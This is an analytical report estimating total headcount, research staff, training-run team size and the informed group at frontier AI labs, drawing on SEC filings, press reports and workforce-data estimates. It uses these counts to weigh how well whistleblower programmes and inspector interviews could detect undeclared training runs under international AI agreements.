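# Total headcount at frontier AI labs and the number of staff on a single training run

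## The four numbers: company, research staff, run team and people who know

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ thousands of people, but a much smaller group prepares and operates the training of any one large model. This difference matters mainly because several proposals for international limits on AI rely on employees to reveal breaches, and employees cannot reveal a training run they don't know about.

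An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts its data well. A training run is one continuous, planned use of a large computing cluster to train one model. A cluster is a collection of specialised chips that work together on a single calculation. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count AI development as large-scale if it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. They add that frontier development was already near hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

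### The stages of a run

Planning starts long before the training run. OpenAI began the project behind GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025, about two years before the run, according to *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5*. That source is a summary by the software vendor ZenML, so the date is best treated as approximate. Machine-learning researchers and systems engineers planned the project together. The systems work was substantial, and OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software stack as GPT-4, according to the web note *GPT 4.5*. Executives are also involved at this stage, since someone has to set aside the money and the chips.

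Researchers then try out their choices on small models in tests called ablations, in which they train a model, change one thing, train it again and compare. Frontier companies publish little about this work. The fullest public account, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), covers a much smaller effort by Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open AI models. It describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the team ran its tests mainly on a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 45 billion tokens (word fragments). The final run used 11 trillion tokens. Computation grows roughly in proportion to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the final run needed around 700 times as much as one test.

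Frontier research can start small too. According to an analysis cited in Scher (2026), *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, developers worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips. But many ideas that do well in small tests fail at larger scale, so some experiments have to be big. A researcher on a small test may contribute to a large run without learning much about it.

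While the tests run, data engineers collect and filter web text, code and mathematics, and researchers decide the proportions of each. Lawyers may have to clear some of the material.

Engineers who know the cluster launch the run. The playbook's contents list gives a fair idea of the sequence: a pre-flight checklist, vanishing throughput, a noisy loss (the measure of the model's prediction error), and a second launch. The engineers then have to keep it running. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, Foreman (2026) set aside about half an hour for starting a run and about an hour for keeping it going. The second part covers hardware failures, shared file systems, checkpoints (saved copies of the half-trained model) and automatic restarts. Besides the engineers who watch the run, this stage needs data-centre technicians to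 repair machines and cluster managers to decide which job gets which chips.

All of this is pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of data. Towards the end, developers often change the data mixture or teach the model to handle longer documents, which Hugging Face treats as a separate stage called mid-training. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from people's ratings of its answers, and some newer techniques. Safety testers examined GPT-4.5 before its release. Product, sales and communications staff also join around then, so if the company means to sell the model, many more people know about it by the end than at the start of the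 run. A company that wanted to hide a run could leave out the product, sales and communications staff.

### Four counts

| Symbol | Name | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Headcount | Everyone the company employs on a given date, not counting contractors |
| R | Research and engineering staff | Employees who build models, data, software or infrastructure, as opposed to sales, legal, finance and similar staff |
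| T | Run team | People whose work in a given period is mainly to prepare, launch and operate one training run |
| K | Informed group | Employees who know that a particular run exists, whether or not they work on it |

Three of the counts fall into a fixed order:

T ≤ K ≤ N

People who spend their days preparing or operating a run know that it exists, so T cannot exceed K. A data engineer might clean a dataset for a secret run while believing it was for something else, but T is meant to count people who knowingly work on the run, so it is better to leave that engineer out. K cannot exceed N because K counts only the company's employees. Outsiders, such as staff at a cloud provider whose chips the company rents, may also know about a run, and inspectors might learn a good deal from them, but they are part of another company's headcount.

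R is smaller than N and usually far larger than T, but it does not fit into the chain because K can be larger or smaller than R and can include people outside it. The chief executive knows about the company's largest run, and the finance staff who budget for the chips and the lawyer who reviews the cloud contract very probably do too. A researcher in R who works on speech recognition may not know about it.

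The unaware share is the part of the workforce that does not know the run exists:

unaware share = 1 − K/N

Since K is at least as large as T, the size of the run team gives only an upper limit on the unaware share, 1 − T/N. In an invented example, a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 150 run the training and 2,000 know about it. The upper limit is then 97%, but the true unaware share is 60%. Nearly everybody at a company can know about a run that has a small team, so estimating K requires separate evidence.

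All four numbers also change with time. T may be a handful of people during planning and many more at launch. K tends to grow throughout the run, because people who learn of it do not forget it, although some leave the company.

### Three levels of awareness

K counts everyone who knows that a run exists, even if they know nothing else about it. Some employees also know how many chips the run uses and for how long, or what the model is for. Fewer still may know that the run breaks a rule, because they would have to know about both the run and the rule, and often what the company has told the authorities.

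An engineer who replaces failed machines in one hall of a data centre might know that a training run exists because her repair tickets show that a single job has occupied all the hall's chips for six weeks. The company might have declared to inspectors that the hall is used only to answer customers' queries. If she has never seen that declaration, her work would not show her that it is false.

The distinction matters because people who report wrongdoing usually understand it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 90% had "complete" knowledge, by which Beri and Baker mean that they knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, if not every detail. If AI companies are similar, K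 overstates the number of likely whistleblowers, perhaps by a lot. However, the sample is small and contains only famous cases in which the report got through, so it omits employees who half-understood something and kept quiet, or whom nobody believed.

Breaches of AI rules may be harder to recognize than typical fraud. Beri and Baker point out that breaches may not be clear-cut and staff may struggle to judge whether an unreleased system counts as high-risk. They suggest that a whistleblower office could include a body to advise people who are unsure.

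Partial knowledge is still useful if someone asks the right question. Baker and colleagues observe that an employee who is unaware of any violation may know facts that contradict the company's declarations. They propose that inspectors let employees check the declarations that concern their own work. The engineer in the example could check the entry for her hall in about a minute.

### What inspectors could learn from staff

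Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways, which they call "layers" of verification, for one state to check that another is keeping an agreement. Three rely on features built into AI chips or on devices attached to them, and much of that technology does not exist yet. The other three rely on people.

Whistleblower programmes give employees a protected way to report violations. Because a company or government might monitor its employees' phones and computers, Baker and colleagues propose that staff regularly visit an office controlled by the inspectors. Every visit would last the same amount of time so that nobody stands out. At a very large firm, only the most relevant employees would go, which takes less effort but reduces coverage and requires the inspectors to know who those employees are.

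Interviews differ in that employees may reveal a violation unintentionally, by giving inconsistent answers. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

National intelligence activities include human sources, intercepted communications and hacking, and they do not need the other side's consent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines them with open reporting. It would protect whistleblowers and grant them asylum, and it would have the United States and China each run a separate verification effort in addition to their existing intelligence services. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are doubtful about how much a state can learn without the other's cooperation. Detailed knowledge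 of what another country's computers are doing is hard to get from outside.

Opinions differ on how well the personnel-based methods would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, partly because of their strong precedent. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three layers unclear. They think whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and interviews on whether the accomplices can lie undetected. Citing the contributor lists of three well-known models, they observe that large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people, but they concede that a violator might confine the work to a small, well-vetted group under surveillance. The more cautious view seems better supported, because precedent shows that governments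 can run such programmes but gives little indication of how many people at an AI company would have anything to report.

The unaware share matters most directly if inspectors choose interviewees at random. The chance that none of m interviewees knows of the run is then roughly the unaware share raised to the power m. In the invented company, where 60% are unaware, that chance is less than 1% for ten interviews. If only the 150 people on the run team knew, it would be about 74% for ten interviews and about 5% for a hundred. Real inspectors would instead interview the people most likely to know, which improves their odds, but a company would coach those same people.

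Written assurances have a similar weakness. Scher discusses a rule requiring several employees from different divisions, perhaps five or more, to regularly sign a statement that no prohibited research is under way. He thinks it would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. One reason is that if most employees don't know about the prohibited research, a company can find five who will sign a false statement in good faith.

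A whistleblower's report could also come too late, since a training run may be over in a few months. At least 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and half of the first reports went to somebody inside the organisation. That was often soon enough for wrongdoing that lasted about three years in the median case.

### Known companies and secret projects

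A "secret training run" can mean two different violations. A company known to the inspectors might carry out an undeclared run on clusters they also know about, or a government might set up a separate project, with its own staff and a hidden data centre, whose existence the inspectors do not suspect. Baker and colleagues treat detecting undeclared runs on known clusters and detecting hidden clusters as separate tasks, and Scher likewise separates covert state projects from established organisations such as OpenAI.

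The four counts apply to an undeclared run inside a known company, the case studied here. A hidden project has no published headcount to divide by. It may well be the harder problem, since Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge for verification. But Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a proposal called Plan A from the forecasting group AI Futures, put about 99% of AI-relevant computing in large data centres that their owners could declare. They also report the proposal's claim that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace. These claims come from people arguing for the plan, but they suggest why a violator might prefer to use an existing company's machines.

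An existing company also needs fewer accomplices. Baker and colleagues list the people who would have information about a violation. For a hidden data centre, the list includes construction and maintenance workers, chip and energy suppliers, and finance, procurement and legal staff. For an undeclared run on a known cluster, it is much shorter: the researchers and engineers who do the work or alter other work to conceal it, the executives and officials who order it, the people who defeat any technical monitoring, and the staff who manage the cluster. The building, chips and electricity contract already exist, and most of the people who arranged them would have no reason to ask what this run is for.

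## Company-wide headcount in filings, company statements and press reports

Headcount is the easiest of the four counts to find, but some published figures are much better than others. Anthropic's latest figure comes from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it made before offering shares to the public. OpenAI's comes from unnamed people who spoke to a newspaper. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI teams belong to larger groups, whose totals include many people who do no AI work.

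The Anthropic figure in the table is from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which cites the filing. The OpenAI figure is from Tetley's *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

| Lab | Date | Employees | Who gives the figure | What a total covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
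| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | 5,300 | IBTimes UK, citing the company's filing | The whole company |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | Tetley, relaying the Financial Times | The whole company |
| Google DeepMind | – | – | – | Alphabet's annual report: the whole group, including Google |
| Meta's AI teams | – | – | – | Meta's annual report: the whole group, including its social networks |
| xAI | – | – | – | Depends on the date, since xAI absorbed X in 2025 and joined SpaceX in 2026 |

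The dashes are gaps in the comparison. They do not mean that nobody has published a count for those units.

### Anthropic

A company must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, before selling shares to the American public. The SEC received Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic reported about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, more than a fivefold increase in 21 months. Headcount grew by about 170% in the final 12 months, so Anthropic must have had roughly 1,960 employees in September 2025.

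A number in a registration statement deserves more trust than one from an anonymous source. Once the statement takes effect, investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sell the shares over untrue statements of material fact, so all of them have a reason to check the figures. However, an error of a few dozen employees would probably not count as material. Anthropic's prospectus was still preliminary on 17 November, and the company warned on the cover that the information was incomplete and might change. The SEC does not vouch for a prospectus's accuracy.

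The headcount fits the revenue figures from the same filing. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic had revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and $6.6 million per employee over the last twelve months. Multiplying $6.6 million by 5,300 employees gives about $35 billion, which leaves about $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025, a plausible figure for a fast-growing company that had earned around $2.5 billion in the previous three quarters. This makes a copying error in the press unlikely, though it can't show that Anthropic counted its staff correctly.

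For earlier years, the best source is The Information, a technology news site. Its late 2023 article *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gave figures for both companies. The site later published organisation charts of Anthropic and OpenAI with a rough headcount for each.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | 375 (February) |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | – |
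| September 2025 | about 1,960 (calculated) | – |
| March 2026 | – | about 4,500 |
| May 2026 | around 3,000 | – |
| July 2026 | – | roughly 4,500 |
| September 2026 | 5,300 | – |
| End of 2026 | – | about 8,000 (planned) |

The Anthropic figure for May 2026 looks too low. If the company had 3,000 employees on 18 May, when The Information last updated its chart, it had added only about 1,000 in the previous seven and a half months and then added 2,300 in the next four and a half. Hiring may have accelerated that sharply, or the figure may have been a couple of months old. Steady percentage growth between the two September figures would have brought Anthropic to 3,000 employees in early March and about 3,700 by mid-May, which would make the May figure nearly a fifth too low.

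Fast growth also means that most employees are new. At least 3,300 of the 5,300, or about 63%, joined after September 2025, and the true share is higher because some hires replaced people who had left. At most about 37% of the workforce could therefore have been at Anthropic during a training run that ended before October 2025. Newer employees may have heard about such a run, but inspectors asking about it would do better to choose interviewees by start date and to find former employees, whom the headcount omits.

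IBTimes UK gives no breakdown of the 5,300 by function. SEC rules call for companies to disclose how many people they employ, where that is material, but do not require them to separate researchers from sales staff. The number of sales staff can't be worked out from revenue either, because revenue rose about thirteenfold in a year while headcount rose 2.7 times, so the ratio between them is not stable.

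The 5,300 figure also excludes people who work for Anthropic without being employees. IBTimes UK mentions consultants among the people whose share sales the company restricts, but does not say how many.

Data-centre staff are probably a larger omission. Anthropic rents a lot of computing power, and Mint reports that it has large contracts with companies including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and SpaceX. The Insider's *SpaceX в проспекте IPO показала убыток в $2,47 млрд от ИИ* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use the Colossus and Colossus II data centres in Memphis. The technicians who repair the machines there work for SpaceX or its suppliers, so inspectors who interviewed only Anthropic's employees would miss them.

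### OpenAI

The Financial Times reported in March 2026, citing two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions from Bloomberg, whose article Fortune carried. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Several outlets repeated the figures, but this is not independent confirmation because all the reports trace back to the same two people.

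Tetley notes that OpenAI had taken new offices in San Francisco, bringing its space in the city to more than a million square feet. That is over 220 square feet for each of 4,500 employees, even if all of them worked there, so the company had room for many more people. The new offices are some evidence of expansion, but they don't show that OpenAI would hire 3,500 more people by December.

On 16 July, The Information still gave OpenAI's headcount as roughly 4,500, although hiring evenly towards 8,000 would have brought it to about 5,900 by then. OpenAI may have fallen far behind its plan, or the 4,500 may have come from the March report, since The Information's figure for Anthropic also appears to have been old. The cautious reading is that 4,500 was the headcount in March 2026 and 8,000 was what OpenAI intended to reach.

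Most of the new employees were to work in product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI was also recruiting for what the Financial Times called "technical ambassadorship", or helping businesses use its tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* links much of the hiring to Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building AI agents into a company's work, because such a product needs developers at the customer's site. This is the outlet's interpretation, but it fits OpenAI's purchases that month. OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing and securing agents, and announced plans to acquire Astral, which makes tools for programmers.

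None of these articles gives a number for each function, so they don't show how much of the growth is in sales and product work. If a quarter of the 3,500 planned hires went into research and engineering, that staff would grow by about 900 people, and if three-quarters did, by about 2,600. Even an exact split wouldn't show how many people know about training runs, because "engineering" covers both the person who keeps a training cluster running and the person who connects ChatGPT to a bank's customer database. Both belong to R, the research and engineering staff, but the second may know no more about a training run than a salesperson does.

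Companies also move employees between projects. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly declared a "code red", paused projects outside the core business and redirected teams to speed up development after Google released Gemini 3. A company that can redirect whole teams within days can enlarge the team on a training run without changing its headcount. Senior titles can also mislead, since Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder who reports to Altman, spends most of his time writing code, according to The Information.

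In March, OpenAI was in advanced talks with private equity firms about a joint venture to promote the use of its software. If such a venture employs its own staff, OpenAI's headcount will understate the number of people selling and installing its products.

### What the 2023 figures say about run teams

Old headcounts set an upper limit on how many of a company's employees could have worked on a training run. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it released GPT-4, but it had trained the model earlier, when it probably had fewer employees. Anthropic had 85 at the start of 2023 and released its first Claude model that March. Cohere, another developer of large language models, had grown to 275 by the end of the year, according to The Information. These limits are high because each total also includes managers, lawyers and people working on other projects. However, the totals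 leave out contractors, staff at cloud providers and anyone who had already left.

A group of 375 people would have made up about 8% of OpenAI in March 2026, and a group of 85 would have made up less than 2% of Anthropic that September. Run teams may well have grown since 2023, because companies now use far larger clusters and divide the work among more specialists. But to keep pace with headcount, they would have had to grow twelvefold at OpenAI and about sixtyfold at Anthropic, which seems unlikely. The run team has probably become a smaller part of each company, which raises the upper limit on the unaware share.

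The share of staff who don't know about the main training run may not have risen as much. In a company of 85, nearly everyone must have known about it, and most of the 5,300 employees may still know about the current one.

### xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Any headcount for xAI needs a date, because the name has covered different organisations. Social Media Today's *SpaceX filing provides insight into X, Grok and xAI* (2026) explains that the social network X, formerly Twitter, became part of xAI in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined company in February 2026. In May, according to The Insider, Elon Musk said that xAI would stop being a separate company and continue within SpaceX as SpaceXAI. A figure from 2024 therefore covers only an AI start-up, while one from late 2025 may also include X's staff.

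Social Media Today reports that X sold $1.8 billion of advertising in 2025, when xAI had total revenue of $3.2 billion. If that total includes X's advertising, as the merger suggests, more than half of xAI's revenue came from the social network, which needs advertising staff and content moderators. In its prospectus, SpaceX (2026) treats AI as one of three segments, alongside space and connectivity. A headcount for that segment would not necessarily count only the people who build Grok, xAI's chatbot.

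Data annotators, who write and grade the examples a model learns from during post-training, complicate the count further. An AI company's headcount includes them if it employs them directly, but not if it buys the same work from a contractor, so two labs with identical research teams could report very different totals. Annotators often don't need to know which model will learn from their examples. A lab that moved a thousand of them onto its payroll might therefore raise the share of its staff who are unaware of a training run without making its runs any more secret.

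The accounts of Google DeepMind's British company could provide a legally attested headcount. UK law requires a company to state its average number of employees over the year, and a large company must also break that number down into categories chosen by its directors. However, the accounts cover only that company's own employees. Google formed the present lab in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, a research team based mainly in the United States, and many of the lab's researchers are employed by other parts of the group. An executive could give a figure for the whole lab, but listeners would have to trust the executive's definition of the lab.

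Meta poses a similar problem. It created Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 to bring its AI work together, so the useful number is that unit's headcount on a particular date. A report of job cuts there would give only the number of people leaving, which is little help without a total before or after the cuts.

Even a perfect count of such a unit might be too narrow. Many of the people who design Google's AI chips and run its data centres work outside Google DeepMind, and some may belong to the run team for a Gemini model. If N is only the lab's headcount, T and K can include people who are not in N, so the order T ≤ K ≤ N may no longer hold. Using the whole group's headcount restores the order but produces a nearly meaningless percentage. If 2,000 people knew about a run at a group with 150,000 employees, almost 99% of the workforce would be unaware of it, mostly because they work on search,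 advertising or phones. A more useful denominator for inspectors would be everyone in the group who works on AI models or on the computers that train them, whichever division employs them.

### How much an error in headcount matters

Even a poor headcount estimate is usually good enough for calculating the upper limit on the unaware share. For a hypothetical run team of 150, using 3,000 for Anthropic's headcount instead of 5,300 lowers the upper limit only from 97% to 95%.

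The share of employees unaware of a run is more sensitive to the headcount used. If 2,000 Anthropic employees knew about a run, that share would be 62% with the higher headcount and 33% with the lower one. Both headcounts are from within a single year, so an estimate of how many employees knew is of little use unless it comes from about the same date as the headcount.

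## Headcount estimated from career profiles and job postings

Workforce-data firms estimate headcounts even for companies that publish none. They count the people who name a company as their employer on LinkedIn and similar sites, then correct the count for known errors. Some estimates break the headcount down by type of job, which the filings and press reports don't do. Recent estimates for Anthropic are fairly close to the filed figures, but those for OpenAI range from about a tenth of the press figure to more than double it.

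### From profiles to a headcount

Revelio Labs, one of these firms, has published its method, which starts with collecting profiles. It has more than 1.1 billion, according to *Revelio Labs*, a page from WRDS, a data service at the Wharton business school. Its sample for US employment has about 104 million profiles and covers about 65% of the US workforce, according to its *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025).

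The firm then removes fake and duplicate profiles. A model checks for signs of a fake, such as digits in a name, missing job dates or too few connections for the claimed seniority. To find duplicates, the firm first groups profiles that share details such as name and education, because comparing every pair would take too long. It then merges profiles within a group that are similar enough.

Each profile must also be matched to the right employer, whether the person writes "Bank of America" or "BofA". By default, Revelio counts a subsidiary's staff as the parent's, even for years before the parent bought it. Revelio Labs' *FAQs* give the example of Whole Foods, whose employees appear in Amazon's headcount from 2008 although Amazon bought the chain in 2017.

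Some profiles are out of date because people are slow to record a new job and especially slow to record a layoff. Revelio compares its old counts with later ones to estimate how many changes are usually recorded late, and adjusts its counts for the latest months to include them.

The next correction is for people who have no profile. If p is the chance that a worker in a given occupation and place has one, each visible worker counts as 1/p people:

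estimated headcount = sum of 1/p over all matched profiles

Revelio counts an engineer in the United States with a 90% chance of having a profile as 1.1 people, and a nurse in Germany with a 25% chance as 4. For its American statistics, it also multiplies each company's count by a factor based on comparing profile counts with outside figures, such as those in listed companies' annual reports (10-Ks). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed in June 2026, so any such factor for them probably came from other companies.

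Finally, Revelio Labs groups job titles by the similarity of the work, according to its *Methodologies*. This produces about 17,000 roles, which the firm combines into as few as ten broad categories. If a title is vague, the model also uses the person's skills, job description, earlier titles and connections.

Many websites that show headcounts don't compile the data themselves. *People Data For Sale* (2025), by the industry analyst Josh Bersin, explains that some firms clean the data and package it for other vendors to build into their own products. Two sites with matching headcounts may therefore have the same supplier.

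### Anthropic

Revelio Labs (2026) estimates that Anthropic had 4,747 employees in June 2026, up from 617 in the third quarter of 2023 and 729 at the end of that year. The year-end count is the better one to compare with The Information's late-2023 figure of 300. The later comparison figures in the table come from Anthropic's filing, as IBTimes UK reported it.

| Date | Revelio Labs | Comparison figure | Revelio too high by |
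|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 729 | 300 (press) | 143% |
| End of 2024 | 1,341 | about 940 (filing) | 43% |
| September 2025 | 2,467 | about 1,960 (calculated from the filing) | 26% |
| June 2026 | 4,747 | about 4,130 to 4,470 (interpolated) | 6–15% |

The last comparison figure is a range interpolated between the company's headcounts for September 2025 and September 2026. The lower value is based on steady percentage growth, and the higher one is based on the company adding the same number of people every month.

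Revelio's percentage error has shrunk a lot, but the number of people it overcounts has changed much less, going from about 430 to 400 to 500, and then to somewhere between 280 and 610 in June 2026. A few hundred profiles that wrongly name Anthropic would produce this pattern if they stayed in the count while the real workforce grew. That is an inference from four data points, but the geography fits it. Revelio places 133 of Anthropic's employees in sub-Saharan Africa, 46 in Arab states and 39 in North Africa. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, examined the company's open roles in early March 2026. Their paper, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), reports sales hiring across Europe and Asia-Pacific but none in Africa or the Middle East. Many of these 218 people are probably contractors or have nothing to do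 with Anthropic. Revelio's weights may increase the error, because one false profile counts as several employees in places where few workers have profiles.

Stricter filtering can make a count too low, as a competitor's test shows. People Data Labs' *Exploring Employee Headcount Accuracy* reports that LinkedIn showed 839 employees at Anthropic in July 2024, including about 120 with nearly empty or irrelevant profiles, while People Data Labs counted 483. Interpolating between 300 employees at the end of 2023 and 940 at the end of 2024 gives roughly 580 to 670, so LinkedIn's count was too high and People Data Labs' too low. People Data Labs counted 356 fewer people than LinkedIn, about three times the number of profiles it had called poor, so its filters probably excluded real employees who post little about themselves. Revelio's estimate for June 2024 was 1,026, higher even than LinkedIn's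 count. Its weights and its inclusion of contractors may have added more people than its filters removed.

Growth rates can be more reliable than headcount levels, because an error that stays at the same percentage cancels out, though an error of a fixed number of people doesn't. Revelio estimates that Anthropic's headcount grew by 84% during 2024, when it actually roughly tripled.

TrueUp, a site that tracks technology companies and their job openings, showed 4,000 employees at Anthropic in July 2026. It credited Workforce.ai, which Transform lists as a Live Data Technologies product built on data about white-collar workers. Interpolation gives 4,300 to 4,600 for mid-July, so this estimate was a little low. In June, TrueUp had shown 3,000 without naming a source. The Information's organisation chart from May, Palazzolo (2026), in *Anthropic*, gave the same number, and TrueUp may have copied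 it. An earlier version of the chart, Pasricha (2025), in *Anthropic*, gave more than 2,000 for November 2025, which does fit the filing.

### OpenAI

Revelio has at least two records for OpenAI. Revelio Labs (2025) lists 464 employees in December 2025 under the name "OpenAI OpCo", an operating company within the business. Another record, Revelio Labs (2026), lists 10,021 in June 2026 under the name "OpenAI Foundation", the nonprofit that controls the business. Unify, a sales software vendor, gives a third estimate in *How Many People Work at OpenAI* (2026).

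| Date | Source | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Revelio Labs, "OpenAI OpCo" | 464 |
| March 2026 | Press report, in The Indian Express | about 4,500 |
| March 2026 | Revelio Labs, "OpenAI Foundation" | 8,532 |
| April 2026 | Unify | 2,659 |
| 5 June 2026 | TrueUp | 8,000 |
| 12 June 2026 | TrueUp | 6,000 |
| June 2026 | Revelio Labs, "OpenAI Foundation" | 10,021 |
| 23 July 2026 | TrueUp, crediting Workforce.ai | 7,000 |

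Revelio's two records probably differ because of how it matches profiles to companies. Hardly any OpenAI employees would list their employer as "OpenAI OpCo LLC", so that record may include only a few hundred profiles with an unusual employer name or link. Its count fell by about 15% in 2024, while the company was growing quickly, and its average salary of $75,500 is about half that of the larger record. Profiles that just say "OpenAI" seem to have been assigned to the foundation, at the top of the corporate structure. Revelio classes the foundation's record as a financial services company, which fits a foundation better than an AI developer. This explanation is inferred, since Revelio does not explain either record.

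The larger record's count is still about 90% above the press figure for March 2026. One reason could be that employers don't have to confirm what people write on their profiles. People Data Labs found an extreme case in Railway, a cloud-computing start-up with roughly 30 employees. LinkedIn listed 3,962, most of whom appeared to work on railways in India. "OpenAI" is a less ambiguous name, but People Data Labs also found that famous companies attract more low-quality profiles, which could inflate OpenAI's count. Some of the surplus may be real contractors, whom Revelio deliberately counts but who would not belong in N.

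False profiles left over from earlier years can't account for the whole gap. At the end of 2023, Revelio counted 3,124 people at OpenAI and The Information reported 770, a difference of about 2,350. By March 2026 the difference was about 4,000, so contractors or new false profiles must have added to it, unless the press figures are wrong. The press figure for March comes from anonymous sources, but they had direct knowledge of the company and are unlikely to have missed several thousand colleagues. Revelio's count for that month also exceeds the 8,000 employees that OpenAI planned to have by December.

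TrueUp's figures for OpenAI are too unstable to establish its headcount. They fell from 8,000 to 6,000 within a week, and since that would be a quarter of the company, the site must have changed its data or its source. The 8,000 could be the planned headcount, copied from the news as the current one. Unify's page gives contradictory counts of engineers (1,480 and 650) and of New York employees (244 and 5,012). The press figure of about 4,500 in March 2026 remains the best available for OpenAI.

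### Finding the researchers

A reliable breakdown by job would give the number of research and engineering staff (R) and perhaps a rough size for a pretraining team. The published breakdowns count either estimated staff or open roles.

| Company | Source and date | Sample | Technical roles | Commercial and other roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revelio Labs, June 2026 | 4,747 estimated staff | Engineering 29% | Sales and marketing 36%, finance and operations 35% |
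| OpenAI | Revelio Labs, June 2026 | 10,021 estimated staff | Engineering 31% | Sales and marketing 34%, finance and operations 35% |
| OpenAI | Unify, April 2026 | 2,659 estimated staff | Engineering 56% | Marketing and product 8%, sales and support 4% |
| Anthropic | Denain and Hutcheson, March 2026 | Open roles | Research 12% | Sales-related 31% |
| OpenAI | Denain and Hutcheson, March 2026 | Open roles | Research 7% | Sales-related 28% |
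| Anthropic | TrueUp, July 2026 | 406 open roles | Software engineering 36%, research 6% | Sales 12%, business operations 10% |

The two staff breakdowns for OpenAI are incompatible. Revelio puts 3,104 people in engineering and Unify puts 1,480, and engineering's share of staff differs almost as much as the number. Neither breakdown has a category for researchers.

Job postings separate research from engineering, but they describe the people a company wants to hire rather than its current staff. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one listing may lead to ten hires or none. They found that the sales-related share of openings had risen within a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. If companies fill these jobs in proportion to the openings, the share of staff who do not work on training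 runs will grow.

Job postings can also show that a team exists. Anthropic was recruiting for a team called Environment Scaling, which builds environments where models practise tasks during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was recruiting for one called Synthetic RL. But a company could staff a secret run with existing employees, without posting any jobs.

The evidence for the other three labs is thinner. Denain and Hutcheson counted nine robotics openings at Google DeepMind and 27 data annotation openings at xAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind advertised no dedicated annotation jobs, so annotators probably inflate xAI's headcount more than theirs. None of these sources breaks down the existing staff of DeepMind, xAI or Meta's AI teams. Matching profiles to these labs would also be difficult, because many researchers may list only "Google" or "Meta" as their employer, and under Revelio's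 default rule a count for xAI could include X's employees from long before the two companies merged.

### One title for everyone

Job titles at Anthropic and OpenAI don't distinguish researchers from engineers. According to Anthropic's 2025 careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, all research and engineering hires have the title "Member of Technical Staff". OpenAI uses the same title. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in 2023 that the company did not want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers", according to *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*, a Business Insider article reposted by 1001rss.

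The article describes two people who took the title at Anthropic. A company spokesperson said that Peter Bailis, formerly chief technology officer of the software company Workday, works on reinforcement learning. Mike Krieger, previously Anthropic's chief product officer, joined its Labs group, which works on the coding tool Claude Code. Their title alone does not show which of them is closer to a training run.

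Revelio's model can use more than job titles, but the other evidence is weak. One source is how other people with the same title at the same firm describe their work. For a member of technical staff at Anthropic, that group ranges from chip programmers to product engineers. A model that relied on past jobs could also misclassify many of Anthropic's technical staff, since about half had no earlier experience in machine learning, according to the company's *Shape how AI meets the world*.

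Another option is to count pretraining staff by the skills they list on their profiles. *LinkedIn data*, a note on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a skill group called "AI engineering", which includes machine learning, deep learning and the software library TensorFlow. This group is a poor match for a pretraining team, because it could include an engineer who adapts Claude for a bank and miss one who keeps a training cluster running but lists only networking and storage.

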